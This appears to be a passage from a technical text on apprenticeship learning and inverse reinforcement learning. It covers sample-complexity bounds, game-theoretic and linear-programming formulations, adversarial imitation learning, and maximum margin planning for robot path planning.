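So far the demonstrator's feature expectations have been exact. In practice they are averages over $m$ recorded trajectories, and Abbeel and Ng's second theorem says how large $m$ must be. They allow half of $\epsilon$ for stopping the search early and half for estimation error. Hoeffding's inequality says that an average of $m$ independent numbers between 0 and 1 misses its true mean by more than $\tau$ with probability at most $2e^{-2\tau^2m}$. Multiplying by $k$ bounds the probability that any feature misses by that much. To keep the length of the whole error vector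 below $\epsilon/2$, they require each feature to be accurate to $\epsilon/(2\sqrt k)$. The result is that

$$m\ \ge\ \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

trajectories suffice for the learner to score within $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator with probability at least $1-\delta$.

With 64 features, a normalised error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the bound is $12{,}800\times7.85$, or about 100,000 trajectories. The gridworld experiment tried up to that many, but a few were enough. The guarantee is also weak in that setting, because an error of 0.1 could be a third of the best possible score. About six of the 64 regions have a reward, their weights sum to 1, and the best region typically gives around 0.3 per step.

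Most of the looseness comes from the $\sqrt k$. Under any allowed reward, the weighted loss is at most the largest single error, but the proof allows for all 64 errors adding up to a larger loss, so it requires every feature to be accurate to 0.00625. Requiring an accuracy of only 0.05 takes about 1,600 trajectories, provided that some mixture of policies can match the estimated averages. Syed and Schapire proved a bound without the factor $k$ for their own algorithm and, after corresponding with Abbeel, said they believed the same analysis applies to the projection version.

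Hoeffding's inequality also allows each feature to vary between 0 and 1 from one trajectory to the next. In the gridworld, the 64 features are shares of the agent's time and sum to 1, so they cannot all vary that much. As a result, 400 trajectories bring the root-mean-square distance between the estimated and true feature expectations to 0.05 or less, with no factor of 64 in the number of trajectories.

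The recordings must also be long enough. Cutting a trajectory off after $H$ steps removes at most $\gamma^H$ from each normalised total, and with $\gamma=0.99$ this bound falls to 0.01 after about 460 steps. The highway experiment used one trajectory per driving style, far too few for the theorem to give a useful guarantee.

Both theorems assume that the true reward is linear in the features. If it differs from the best linear approximation by up to $\rho$ in some states, any policy's value changes by at most $\rho/(1-\gamma)$, so the difference in value between the learner and the demonstrator changes by at most $2\rho/(1-\gamma)$. Abbeel and Ng state the extra loss as $O(\rho)$ and call it graceful degradation. With $\gamma=0.99$, the bound is $200\rho$. An error of 0.01 per step could then reduce the learner's value by 2 points when the best possible value is about 100, which seems tolerable.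 But if the features omit something the demonstrator cares about a great deal, such as pedestrians, $\rho$ is as large as the penalty for hitting one, and the bound is too loose to be useful.

### A game between a reward and a policy

The min-max problem from the previous section can be read as a two-player game. A policy player chooses a mixture $\psi$, and a reward player chooses the weights $w$ that are worst for it compared with the demonstrator:

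$$\max_\psi\ \min_w\ \big[w\cdot\mu(\psi)-w\cdot\mu_E\big].$$

If $w$ can be any vector of length at most 1, a mixture's worst shortfall equals the distance between its feature expectations and the demonstrator's, so the best mixture is the one that minimizes this distance.

Syed and Schapire instead required the reward player to choose non-negative weights that sum to 1, with features ranging from −1 to 1. The designer therefore has to know whether more of each feature is good or bad, other things being equal. The worst reward for the learner then puts all its weight on the single feature where the learner compares least favourably with the demonstrator.

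The value of this game cannot be negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the value is the same whichever player commits first. If the reward player commits first, the policy player can reply with the best policy for that reward, which scores at least as well as the demonstrator. The value can be positive, in which case the learner beats the demonstrator under every allowed reward.

This happens on the toy road if the demonstrator weaves between lane and verge in a 60/40 ratio. Let one feature be +1 in the lane and another be −1 on the verge. The demonstrator's feature expectations are $(5.4,-3.6)$, and a driver who always stays in the lane has $(9,0)$. The second driver is better by 3.6 on both features, and therefore by 3.6 under any non-negative weights that sum to 1. Abbeel and Ng's mixture does not use the signs, so it would match the demonstrator and spend 40% of its time on the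 verge.

### The multiplicative-weights algorithm

The game has one column for every deterministic policy, too many to write down. Syed and Schapire solve it with an algorithm of Freund and Schapire's that needs only a planner and the feature expectations of the policies the planner returns. It starts with equal weights on the $k$ features and runs for $T$ rounds. In each round, it normalises the weights to sum to 1, finds the best policy for the resulting reward, computes that policy's feature expectations $\mu$, and updates each weight:

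$$W_i\ \leftarrow\ W_i\,\beta^{\,g_i},\qquad g_i=\frac{(1-\gamma)(\mu_i-\mu_{E,i})+2}{4},\qquad \beta=\frac{1}{1+\sqrt{2\ln k/T}}.$$

The number $g_i$ lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the learner does better on feature $i$. Since $\beta$ is below 1, features on which the learner is ahead lose weight relative to those on which it is behind. Suppose there are three features, each with a weight of one third, and 100 rounds. If the latest policy is ahead of the demonstrator by a normalised 0.4 on speed, behind by 0.2 on avoiding collisions and level on staying on the road, the weights become 33.0% for speed, 33.6% for avoiding collisions and 33.4% for staying on the road. After all $T$ rounds, the algorithm returns a mixture that gives each round's policy probability $1/T$, and needs no final quadratic program.

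The guarantee is that the mixture scores at least the demonstrator's value plus the value of the game, minus $\epsilon$. Ignoring errors in planning and representation, it needs

$$T\ \ge\ \frac{9\ln k}{2(\epsilon'(1-\gamma))^2},\qquad m\ \ge\ \frac{2}{(\epsilon'(1-\gamma))^2}\ln\frac{2k}{\delta},\qquad \epsilon'=\epsilon/3.$$

The multiplicative-weights bound on the number of rounds grows with $\ln k$, rather than with $k\ln k$ as in Abbeel and Ng's theorem. For 64 features and the same error and confidence as before, it gives about 17,000 rounds and 14,000 trajectories, compared with 56,000 and 100,000 from Abbeel and Ng's formulas. But the argument without the logarithm gave a bound of only 6,400 rounds for the projection version. With these constants, the multiplicative-weights bound drops below that one only somewhere between 200 and 300 features, so its slower growth with $k$ helps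 mainly when there are many features.

Knowing the signs of the reward weights made a large difference in Syed and Schapire's driving simulator. The projection version had as many incidents as the two poor drivers it copied. Their algorithm learned to drive as fast as the driver who did not care about collisions, but had 0.5 collisions per second compared with that driver's 1.1. From the slow driver who tried to crash, it learned to drive at medium speed without colliding or leaving the road.

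They also ran a version with no demonstrator, by setting $\mu_E$ to zero. That policy drove at medium speed with no collisions and no trips off the road, the same reported result as with the crashing driver. The demonstration had apparently contributed nothing, and the signs the designer gave the features had determined the behaviour. This is an improvement if the demonstrator was a bad driver, but if he wanted to hit cars, as in the "nasty" style of the 2004 experiment, the algorithm has ruled out the correct reward from the start.

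A designer who doesn't know whether a feature should raise or lower the reward can include both the feature and its negative. The reward player can then put equal weight on the two so that they cancel, which means the learner can no longer outperform the demonstrator under every allowed reward. The value of the game is then zero, and the algorithm goes back to imitating the demonstrator.

### One linear program

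Visitation counts make it possible to solve the same game without a loop. Abbeel and Ng had suggested in 2004 that a linear program over these counts might give an alternative algorithm, and Syed and colleagues worked one out:

$$\max_{B,\,x}\ B\quad\text{subject to}\quad B\ \le\ \sum_{s,a}f_i(s,a)\,x(s,a)-\mu_{E,i}\ \text{ for every feature } i,$$

with $x\ge0$ and the flow constraint that makes $x$ the counts of some policy. $B$ is the learner's smallest advantage over the demonstrator on any feature. The solver raises it as far as possible, and the resulting counts define a single policy that depends only on the present state.

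On a 128 by 128 gridworld with 64 regions, the linear program took 80 seconds to find a policy worth at least 95% of the demonstrator's value, while the fastest multiplicative-weights variant took 308 seconds. On a 48 by 48 grid where every cell was its own region, the linear program took 11 seconds and the fastest variant took 1,128. The linear program is faster because it needs only one call to the solver. A multiplicative-weights variant that called a linear programming solver in every round took 4,953 seconds on the 128 by 128 grid. However, the linear program requires the complete table of transition probabilities and a variable for every state-action pair, so it can't be used when the designer has only a simulator.

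The demonstrator was optimal in all of these timing runs. Syed and colleagues also built three drivers who each excelled on one feature and were mediocre on the other two, and scored the learned policies under 10,000 randomly drawn sets of weights:

| Demonstrator | Demonstrator's score | Multiplicative weights | Linear program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives fast | 8.25 | 9.83 | 8.84 |
| Avoids collisions | 6.32 | 8.76 | 7.26 |
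| Stays on the road | 7.49 | 9.74 | 8.12 |

Both methods beat every demonstrator, but the linear program gained much less. Syed and colleagues describe this as a failure to break ties well among policies that are all better than the demonstrator's. Adding a third feature to the toy road, for a slip road that every driver passes through exactly once, creates such ties. No policy can beat the weaving driver on that feature, so $B$ is zero at best, and the program may return any policy that is at least as good as the weaving driver's on the other two features, including the weaving driver's own. The multiplicative-weights algorithm always keeps some weight on the lane and the verge, so its planner chooses the lane in every round. Both methods have the same formal guarantee, which covers only the worst feature.

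### The slow tail of the projection version

For problems too large for a linear program, how fast the loop converges still matters. When the distance falls as $D/\sqrt n$, halving it takes four times as many rounds, which is why the three-policy example needed more than a thousand rounds to come within 0.01. Since an optimal demonstrator lies on the boundary of the set, Zahavy and colleagues checked whether other known conditions for faster convergence apply. The Frank-Wolfe method also converges faster if the boundary is curved everywhere, but the feature expectations of a finite MDP's policies form a polytope, which has flat faces. Mixing in a random policy could move the target slightly inwards, but this does not reliably work when the target is an estimate, because nobody knows how far outside the polytope it lies, or in which direction.

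Zahavy and colleagues fix this with a 1970 variant of Frank-Wolfe that adds "away steps". In each round, the method compares a move towards the planner's new policy with a move away from the policy in the current mixture that scores worst under the current weights, and takes the one along which the distance falls more steeply. The half squared distance then shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\rho n}$, where $\rho=(1-\gamma)^2C^2/(8k)$ and $C$ is the smallest gap between any face of the polytope and the hull of the remaining corners. The number of rounds therefore grows only with $\log(1/\epsilon)$, which they believed was the first such rate for apprenticeship learning.

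How fast that is depends on $C$, and Zahavy and colleagues leave bounding $C$ in terms of the MDP as an open problem. If the normalised gap were 0.01 with 64 features, the formula would give about 45 million rounds to guarantee an error of 0.1, compared with 6,400 from the ordinary bound. In experiments on a 5 by 5 gridworld and a car simulator, averaged over ten runs each, however, away steps had a clear advantage, which grew as the planning and the estimates of feature expectations became more accurate.

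The multiplicative-weights algorithm cannot match that rate. Zahavy and colleagues note that methods of its kind need on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ rounds. The algorithm's final mixture gives every round's policy the same probability, so the total probability of poor early policies shrinks only as the number of rounds grows.

*Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) shows that the game becomes the Frank-Wolfe method if the reward player always picks the reward that is worst for all the learner's past policies taken together, and the policy player replies with the best policy for that reward. The paper also mentions a "fully corrective" variant, which searches all mixtures of past policies in each round and does at least as well per step as moving along a single line. Abbeel and Ng's max-margin version is fully corrective in this sense.

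### From linear rewards to a trained classifier

The same game leads to a widely used method with no hand-made features. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, put the earlier methods into one formula in which only the class of rewards differs. Weights of length at most 1 give Abbeel and Ng's problem, and non-negative weights that sum to 1 give Syed and Schapire's. If the class contains every function of state and action, the learner has no shortfall only when it reproduces the demonstrator's visitation counts exactly. With a finite recording, it would then have to avoid every state-action pair missing from the recording.

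Ho and Ermon therefore allow a very large class of rewards but add a penalty that depends on the demonstrations. With their penalty, the reward player's problem becomes training a classifier $D(s,a)$ that estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the learner:

$$\min_\pi\ \max_D\ E_\pi[\log D(s,a)]+E_{\pi_E}[\log(1-D(s,a))]-\lambda H(\pi).$$

Here $E_{\pi_E}$ averages over the demonstrator's behaviour, and $H$ measures how random the policy is. The learner's reward is $-\log D(s,a)$, which is high where the classifier classifies the pair as the demonstrator's. Arbital's essay described step 2 of the 2004 procedure as training a classifier, and this method actually trains one. With the best possible classifier, the policy minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the learner's and the demonstrator's visitation counts, which is zero only when they are identical.

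In each round, the procedure runs the current policy, slightly adjusts the classifier to separate the new trajectories from the demonstrator's, and adjusts the policy to collect more of the resulting reward, limiting how far the policy can change at once. The policy and the classifier are both neural networks, and no round requires solving a planning problem to completion. Generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce images that a classifier can't distinguish from real ones, have the same structure.

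On nine simulated control tasks, Ho and Ermon compared the adversarial method with behavioural cloning and with two methods that used the older linear reward classes. The linear methods also trained neural-network policies with the same amount of simulator practice, so the comparison mostly tests the reward classes rather than the original procedures. The linear methods did well on simple tasks such as balancing a pole, but on a four-legged "Ant" robot they produced policies worse than acting at random. The adversarial method almost always reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance on the harder tasks, and it matched the demonstrator on a simulated humanoid, where cloning stayed below 60%. Cloning needed less data on one arm-reaching task. The adversarial method needed about as much practice in the simulator as it had taken to train the demonstrator from the true reward.

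With the larger reward class, the learned reward is even less informative. Once the learner's visit frequencies match the demonstrator's, the best classifier outputs one half everywhere, so the reward is constant and every policy is optimal under it.

### When the transitions are unknown

Abbeel and Ng's bounds do not depend on the number of states because the planner is given the transition probabilities. Syed and Schapire sketch an extension that estimates these probabilities from the demonstrations and treats rarely visited state-action pairs as leading to a dead end. The number of trajectories it needs grows with the cube of the number of states. For the 2004 gridworld, which has 16,384 cells, that cube is over four trillion, before multiplying by the other factors in the bound.

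Later methods let the learner practise in the environment, and their analyses count expert samples and interactions separately. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) lists several results of this type. For a finite MDP with $S$ states, $A$ actions, episodes of $H$ steps and a deterministic demonstrator, one method needs on the order of $H^{3/2}S/\epsilon$ expert samples and $H^3S^2A/\epsilon$ interactions. In linear MDPs, where $d$ known features determine both rewards and transitions, another method needs on the order of $H^2d/\epsilon^2$ expert samples and $H^4d^3/\epsilon^2$ interactions. The linear bounds again do not depend on the number of states, and the number of expert samples grows with $d/\epsilon^2$, much as Abbeel and Ng's grows with $k/\epsilon^2$.

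Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, show that knowing the reward cannot substitute for knowing the transitions. They construct two-step problems in which the learner knows the exact reward and can ask the demonstrator what to do in any state it reaches, but still needs a number of rounds proportional to the number of states divided by $\epsilon$. The reward identifies the good states but not the actions that lead to them. On the toy road, the learner would know that the lane is worth 1 and the verge −1, but not which way to turn the wheel. A planner with both the reward and the transition table could solve the same problems without demonstrations.

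Their own algorithm, called OVI, therefore replaces the reward in the game with the demonstrator's value function $Q(s,a)$, the total expected from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then behaving like the demonstrator. This function contains information about where actions lead. The learner starts with a class of candidate functions that includes the true one and learns one time step of the task at a time:

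1. Run the policy learned so far up to step $h$, and ask the demonstrator for an action in each state reached.
2. Choose the candidate $Q$ that most favours the demonstrator's actions over the learner's.
3. Multiply the learner's probability of each action by $e^{\eta Q(s,a)}$, where $\eta$ is a small step size, and rescale.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, average the resulting policies, and go on to step $h+1$.

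The update in step 3 uses the multiplicative-weights rule again, applied to actions instead of features. The number of questions to the demonstrator grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate functions and with $H^5/\epsilon^4$, or $H^5/\epsilon^2$ if the class of functions is convex. It does not depend on the number of states. For ten steps and an error of 0.1, $H^5/\epsilon^4$ is a billion, so this bound is probably about as loose in practice as the one from 2004.

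The learner must be able to ask questions for this result to hold. Viano and colleagues also prove that a learner with only recorded demonstrations can need a number of trajectories proportional to the number of states, even with two decision steps and two candidate value functions. Recordings are enough if the learner has a small class of policies that contains the demonstrator's, which is the assumption behind behavioural cloning.

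In experiments on four standard control tasks, the learner had either ten recorded trajectories or ten rounds of questions, and its neural network was progressively shrunk relative to the demonstrator's. Behavioural cloning and DAgger, a method that also asks questions but copies the answers directly, did well with a full-sized network and got worse as it shrank. OVI performed well even at the smallest size, although the version tested was an approximation that the theorem does not cover. In a separate synthetic problem, OVI's return approached the demonstrator's faster than DAgger's did, but OVI's trajectories did not become more like the demonstrator's during training.

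## Setting up maximum margin planning and its loss-augmented margin

The methods described so far look for a policy that scores about as well as the demonstrator in the MDP where the demonstrations took place. In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) instead tried to reproduce a demonstrator's behaviour on maps that no demonstration covers. They worked on outdoor mobile robots. Engineers usually hand-build the function that turns terrain features into costs for these robots' path planners, but they wanted to learn it from example paths.

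Path planners minimise costs, and a cost is a negative reward. From here on, $w\cdot f$ is therefore a cost, and the demonstrated path should come out cheaper than its alternatives instead of scoring higher. (The 2006 paper works in rewards, so its formulas have the opposite signs.)

### Many maps and one set of weights

Each training example consists of a map, a demonstrated path across it from a start to a goal, and a loss field. The loss field gives each state-action pair a number for how bad it is to visit it instead of following the demonstrated path. The maps can differ in size, layout, start and goal, but they must share the same features, such as elevation, slope and vegetation, because the learner fits a single weight vector $w$ to all of them. On a new map, the robot computes each cell's cost from its features and these weights, then calls the planner.

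Let $x$ be the visitation counts of a path, as before. If nothing is random and the path never repeats itself, $x$ is 1 for each state-action pair on the path and 0 for the rest. Let $c_i$ list the costs that the weights assign to the state-action pairs of map $i$, and let $l_i$ be that map's loss field. The cost of a path is $c_i\cdot x$ and its loss is $l_i\cdot x$. The demonstrated path $x_i$ has a loss of zero. The same notation covers maps where actions have random effects and demonstrations that are whole policies.

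### From a margin to a planning problem

The demonstrated path must be cheaper than each alternative by at least that alternative's loss:

$$c_i\cdot x_i\ \le\ c_i\cdot x-l_i\cdot x\quad\text{for every path } x \text{ on map } i.$$

The demonstration must have a higher total reward than any other path, by a margin that grows with how much that path differs from the demonstration.

Suppose a small map has two routes to the goal. The demonstrator takes four cells of road, although a shortcut crosses only two cells of grass. Let each road cell cost $r$ and each grass cell cost $g$. Each cell off the demonstrated path has a loss of 1, so the shortcut's loss is 2. The margin constraint is then $4r\le 2g-2$, which means the shortcut must cost at least 2 more than the road route.

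A real map has far more routes. On a grid of 100 by 100 cells, there are more than $10^{58}$ ways to travel between opposite corners even if the robot can move only up and right, and each adds a constraint. But if the requirement holds for the alternative with the smallest right-hand side, it holds for all the others too. The constraints for one map therefore collapse to

$$c_i\cdot x_i\ \le\ \min_x\ (c_i-l_i)\cdot x.$$

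The minimum on the right is an ordinary planning problem on a map with costs $c_i-l_i$, so any lowest-cost path planner can solve it. Subtracting the loss field lowers the cost of bad alternatives. If the demonstrated path still has the lowest cost on this altered map, then on the original map it beats every alternative by the required margin. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) gives the algorithm in the same form, with the planner running on every example's loss-augmented cost map in each round.

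The objective needs two more ingredients. As in a support vector machine, the margin means something only if the size of the weights is limited, so Ratliff and colleagues look for the shortest weight vector that achieves it. There may also be no weights that achieve it on every map, so each example gets a slack $\zeta_i$, the amount by which it may miss its requirement:

$$\min_{w,\,\zeta}\ \frac1N\sum_i\zeta_i+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad c_i\cdot x_i\ \le\ \min_x\,(c_i-l_i)\cdot x+\zeta_i.$$

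The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between margin violations and the norm of the weight vector. The 2006 version also allows squared slacks and a per-example factor that keeps long paths from dominating short ones.

### The hinge form and why it bounds the loss

At the optimum, each slack is exactly as large as the violation it covers, because anything larger would raise the objective for no benefit. Substituting the violation for the slack removes the constraints:

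$$R(w)=\frac1N\sum_i\Big[c_i\cdot x_i-\min_x\,(c_i-l_i)\cdot x\Big]+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2.$$

The bracket is zero while the margin holds and rises once it fails, like the "hinge loss" of a support vector machine. It cannot be negative, because the demonstrated path is one of the paths in the minimum. The whole function is convex, so it has no poor local minima, but it has kinks where the planner switches from one path to another. Ratliff and colleagues minimise it with subgradients. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2007) also proposed this method for other large problems of this type in *(Online) Subgradient Methods for Structured Prediction*.

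The quantity a designer would like to minimise is the loss of the path that the robot will actually take. Call that path $\hat x$. It is the cheapest path under $c_i$, with no loss subtracted. Its loss is awkward to minimise directly, because small changes to the weights usually leave the path as it was, until at some point the planner switches routes and the loss jumps. The bracket changes continuously, and it is never smaller than this loss:

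$$c_i\cdot x_i-\min_x\,(c_i-l_i)\cdot x\ \ \ge\ \ c_i\cdot x_i-(c_i-l_i)\cdot\hat x$$
$$=\ (c_i\cdot x_i-c_i\cdot\hat x)+l_i\cdot\hat x\ \ \ge\ \ l_i\cdot\hat x.$$

The first inequality holds because $\hat x$ is one of the paths over which the minimum is taken, and the second because $\hat x$ has a planning cost no higher than that of the demonstrated path. Reducing the objective therefore lowers an upper bound on the robot's loss, at least on the training maps.

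### The compact quadratic program

Another method solves the problem without calling a planner in a loop. The minimum over paths is a linear program over visitation counts, with the flow constraint that Syed and colleagues used. Its dual, a second linear program with the same optimal value, has one variable $v(s)$ per state, which represents the cost of getting from that state to the goal. The dual maximises the value at the start state, subject to the constraint that, for every state and available action, the state's value is at most the action's cost plus the expected value of the next state.

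After this substitution, the margin requirement reads "the demonstrated path costs at most the largest achievable start value, plus slack". To show that this holds, it is enough to exhibit one set of values that is large enough. The maximisation can therefore disappear from the constraint, and the solver chooses the values $v_i$ along with the weights:

$$\min_{w,\,\zeta,\,v}\ \frac1N\sum_i\zeta_i+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad c_i\cdot x_i\ \le\ d_i\cdot v_i+\zeta_i,$$
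$$v_i(s)\ \le\ (c_i-l_i)(s,a)+\sum_{s'}p_i(s'|s,a)\,v_i(s')\quad\text{for every } s \text{ and } a.$$

Here $d_i$ is the distribution over starting states. On the small map, the second line requires the start value to be at most $4r$ by the road and at most $2g-2$ across the grass, the same two quantities as before.

The number of constraints now grows in proportion to the number of state-action pairs, rather than exponentially, but it is still large. A map of 100 by 100 cells with eight possible moves from each cell adds about 80,000 constraints. Ratliff and colleagues point out that the program is at least as hard as solving a single MDP by linear programming, and that specialised planners are often much faster. They present the program as a correct but usually impractical alternative.

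### Road and grass, solved

The shortest weight vector that satisfies $2g-4r\ge2$ has $r=-0.4$ and $g=0.2$. The route has four road cells and the shortcut only two grass cells, so lowering $r$ widens the gap twice as fast as raising $g$ by the same amount. The shortest vector therefore meets the margin mostly by lowering $r$, which makes the road's cost negative.

These costs work on the training map. On a map with two roads to the goal, one of four cells and one of six, the planner would take the longer road because its total cost is −2.4 rather than −1.6. On a map where the road forms a loop, no lowest-cost path exists, because each lap lowers the total. A* search, the planner that Ratliff and colleagues used, saves time by relying on an estimate of the remaining cost that is never too high. No such estimate exists when the remaining cost has no lower limit, so A* needs a constraint that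 keeps all costs positive.

If all features are non-negative, resetting any negative weight to zero keeps the costs from going negative. Another option is to require every cell to cost at least some small positive amount and repeatedly correct the worst violation. With a minimum of 0.1 on the small map, the shortest weights become $r=0.1$ and $g=1.2$, which seems a much more sensible description of somebody who prefers roads.

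Those are the weights when the margin must hold. With slack, the result depends on $\lambda$:

| $\lambda$ | $r$ | $g$ | Cost of road route | Cost of shortcut | Hinge bracket | Loss of planner's path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 2 |

At $\lambda=5$, the planner takes the demonstrated route even though the bracket is 1.6, so the upper bound on the loss can be well above the actual loss. At $\lambda=20$, the penalty on large weights outweighs the only demonstration, and the planner drives across the grass. Without the floor, the planner would still take the road here, because a larger $\lambda$ would shrink both weights in proportion.

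*Learning to Search*, a later paper by Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell, ensures that costs are positive by learning their logarithm and exponentiating it. This also lets costs vary over a much wider range. On one held-out region, where the only features were blurred copies of a greyscale satellite image, the original linear method produced costs so nearly uniform that the planner minimised distance. The exponentiated version reproduced the demonstrator's behaviour within six iterations. The features were deliberately crude to make the difference visible, but the exponentiated version also did better on a similar problem with more realistic features.

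As in Abbeel and Ng's procedure, the answer depends on the units of the features. If the designer counts grass in half-cells, the shortest weights without the floor give a road cell a cost of −0.25 and a grass cell 0.5, compared with −0.4 and 0.2 before. Ratliff and colleagues acknowledge this problem in the linear method. They note that a feature with ten times the range of another is likely to dominate, because a small weight on it changes the costs as much as a large weight on the other.

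### Choosing the loss field

The simplest loss field is the one used above, which is 0 on the demonstrated path and 1 everywhere else. A path's loss is then the number of cells it visits that the demonstrator did not. If actions have random effects, the field can instead penalise taking a different action from the demonstrator's in a state the demonstrator reaches, or entering states the demonstrator avoids.

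Ratliff and colleagues got somewhat better results in 2006 from a smoothed loss field, which rises gradually from 0 on the demonstrated path to 1 far from it. People do not draw paths to the exact cell, and smoothing makes a route alongside the demonstrated one count as nearly correct. In a version from the later paper, the loss is roughly $1-e^{-d^2/\sigma^2}$, where $d$ is the distance from a cell to the nearest demonstrated cell. (The printed formula lacks the minus sign in the exponent.) If $\sigma$ is two cells, a neighbouring cell has a loss of 0.22 and a cell four away has a loss of 0.98.

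Scaling the margin with the loss matters most for near-duplicates of the demonstrated path. Suppose a third route on the small map differs from the demonstrated one in a single cell that is 90% road and 10% grass, so it costs $0.1(g-r)$ more. A uniform margin of 2 for every alternative would require $g-r\ge20$, so with the same floor on $r$ the grass would have to cost 20.1 instead of 1.2. If a smoothed field gives that cell a loss of 0.1, the requirement is only $g-r\ge1$, which $r=0.1$ and $g=1.2$ already satisfy. If the cell were entirely road, the two routes would cost the same under any weights, so a uniform margin would leave a slack of 2 on this map even if the weights kept the robot off the grass.

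A uniform margin is also harder to compute with. It cannot be split among cells, so one cannot subtract it from the cost map and run the planner. One would have to find the lowest-cost path other than the demonstrated one. Ratliff and colleagues also bound the total loss that the learner accumulates over a sequence of maps, and their bound does not depend on the size of the maps. With a loss of 0 or 1 for a whole path, they say, the bound would be much weaker and would grow with the size of the domain.

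A distance-based loss field measures how closely a path resembles the demonstrated one, not how harmful it is. Under the simplest field, a route that cuts one corner and goes over a cliff has a loss of 1, while a safe detour of fifty cells has a loss of 50. The designer can correct this by marking particular states as bad, so that the demonstrated path must beat any path through them by a wider margin. Ratliff and colleagues suggest two other ways to build in prior knowledge. The designer can shrink the weights towards a prior guess instead of zero, as Junca and Leiva later did for apprenticeship learning, or add constraints, such as requiring one area to have at least twice the cost of another.

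Other tasks need a more carefully chosen measure of closeness. For a robot hand learning to grasp objects, Ratliff and colleagues defined the loss as the total distance between the learner's fingertips and the demonstrator's, with fingers matched to make that total as small as possible. Because the hand is symmetric, two grasps can have very different control settings and still hold the object in nearly the same way. A loss based on the settings would have required a wide margin between them.

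### The path-planning experiments of 2006

For the experiments, Ratliff and colleagues divided each map into a grid, let the robot move to any of the eight neighbouring cells, planned with A*, and penalised squared slack.

In the first experiment, the features came from a single satellite image. The researchers sorted its pixels into five colour classes and added blurred copies so that each cell also carried information about its surroundings. They trained the learner twice in one part of the map, once on a path that kept to the road and once on a path that stayed hidden among the trees. On a separate region, the first set of weights produced a path along the road and the second a path through the trees. The features and the algorithm were the same in both runs, so the difference must have come from the demonstrations. However, the only evidence is pictures of one region, and the researchers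 don't report how often the method worked.

The second experiment used laser readings from a helicopter flight. The features included the mean and standard deviation of elevation, reflectance and colour in each cell, and measures of local shape. On held-out ground, the planned path often matched the one the teacher had drawn. When it did not match, it still avoided buildings and grass and followed an efficient route along the roads. The path planned on the loss-augmented map was generally worse than the final path, as expected, because the loss field makes bad ground look attractive.

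Ratliff and colleagues compared this with two alternatives. The first was a classifier that predicted the teacher's next move from the features of the current cell and the distance and direction to the goal. It was right 70 to 85% of the time, but its paths were poor. Even at 85% accuracy, it would make twenty correct moves in a row only about 4% of the time if errors were independent. This is the same weakness seen in behavioural cloning, but the researchers also had trouble engineering good features for the classifier, so a better-designed one might have done better.

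The second alternative was to label costs by hand, with a trainer marking regions of low, medium and high cost and a regression extending these labels to the rest of the map. The trainer understood the planner, could retrain after looking at the results, and had already seen the cost maps that maximum margin planning had produced. The resulting map looked right, but the paths planned on it were significantly worse than those from maximum margin planning. A planner adds up costs over hundreds of cells, so the ratios between them matter, and a person can easily misjudge these ratios even after ranking the terrain types correctly. Maximum margin planning had a lower loss on held-out ground than the hand-labelled costs, and the classifier had a much larger loss than either.

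The later paper has more extensive evidence, though for the exponentiated method with more flexible cost functions. Crusher, a six-wheeled vehicle, drove the same course with different overhead cost maps while its onboard perception system scored the risk of the ground it crossed. At one site, the total cost was 11,108 with the learned map and 14,385 with a map that engineers had tuned by hand. At a second site, it was 17,942 with the learned map and 21,220 with the hand-tuned one. Crusher drove slightly farther with the learned maps but faster on average. These results are encouraging but imprecise, because each site had only one course.

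Road navigation gave a less favourable result. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) tested the later version of maximum margin planning on recorded trips in nine metropolitan areas. Training started from the baseline, which was predicted travel time plus hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. For cars, routes learned with a linear cost function matched drivers' routes exactly 42.4% of the time, against 42.7% for the baseline, and average overlap with drivers' routes fell from 0.68 to 0.65. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, exact matches rose from 44.8% to 46.9%. Giving every road segment its own adjustable cost raised exact matches for cars to 48.5%, but those costs cannot be applied to roads missing from the training data. According to the paper, the method scales well because each training step needs only a shortest-path search,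 but it lacks robustness to real-world noise.

### The dispute over feature matching

In 2006, Ratliff and colleagues argued that Abbeel and Ng's approach of matching feature expectations rests on strong assumptions: that the demonstrator acts nearly optimally in the MDP, and that the learner can nearly match the demonstrator's totals. Maximum margin planning assumes only that the aim is to reproduce the behaviour, and it uses the MDP just as a convenient way to structure the output. In *Learning to Search*, they went further and called the matching requirement "simultaneously over-constrained and ill-posed".

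They say it is over-constrained because, on real problems, there is almost never an optimal policy with the demonstrated feature totals. People rarely act optimally, and they do not really act in the MDP that the engineer wrote down. It is ill-posed because, once the learner may randomise, infinitely many policies have the right totals, and these can behave very differently.

The first charge is weaker than it sounds. Abbeel and Ng say that the demonstrator need not be optimal, and their mixtures can match totals that no single policy has, as in the three-policy example. The true feature expectations of any policy the demonstrator follows in the MDP are attainable, because the demonstrator attains them. For estimates that no mixture can reach, Abbeel and Ng's full proof shows convergence to a small ball around the estimate that contains attainable points. The charge's point about the model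 still stands. If the engineer's map omits something the driver can see or do, no mixture is guaranteed to come close.

The second criticism is correct, as the weaving driver on the toy road showed, but it matters only if the features omit something the demonstrator cares about. Two matching policies can then differ in that respect, and the procedure has no basis for preferring the better one.

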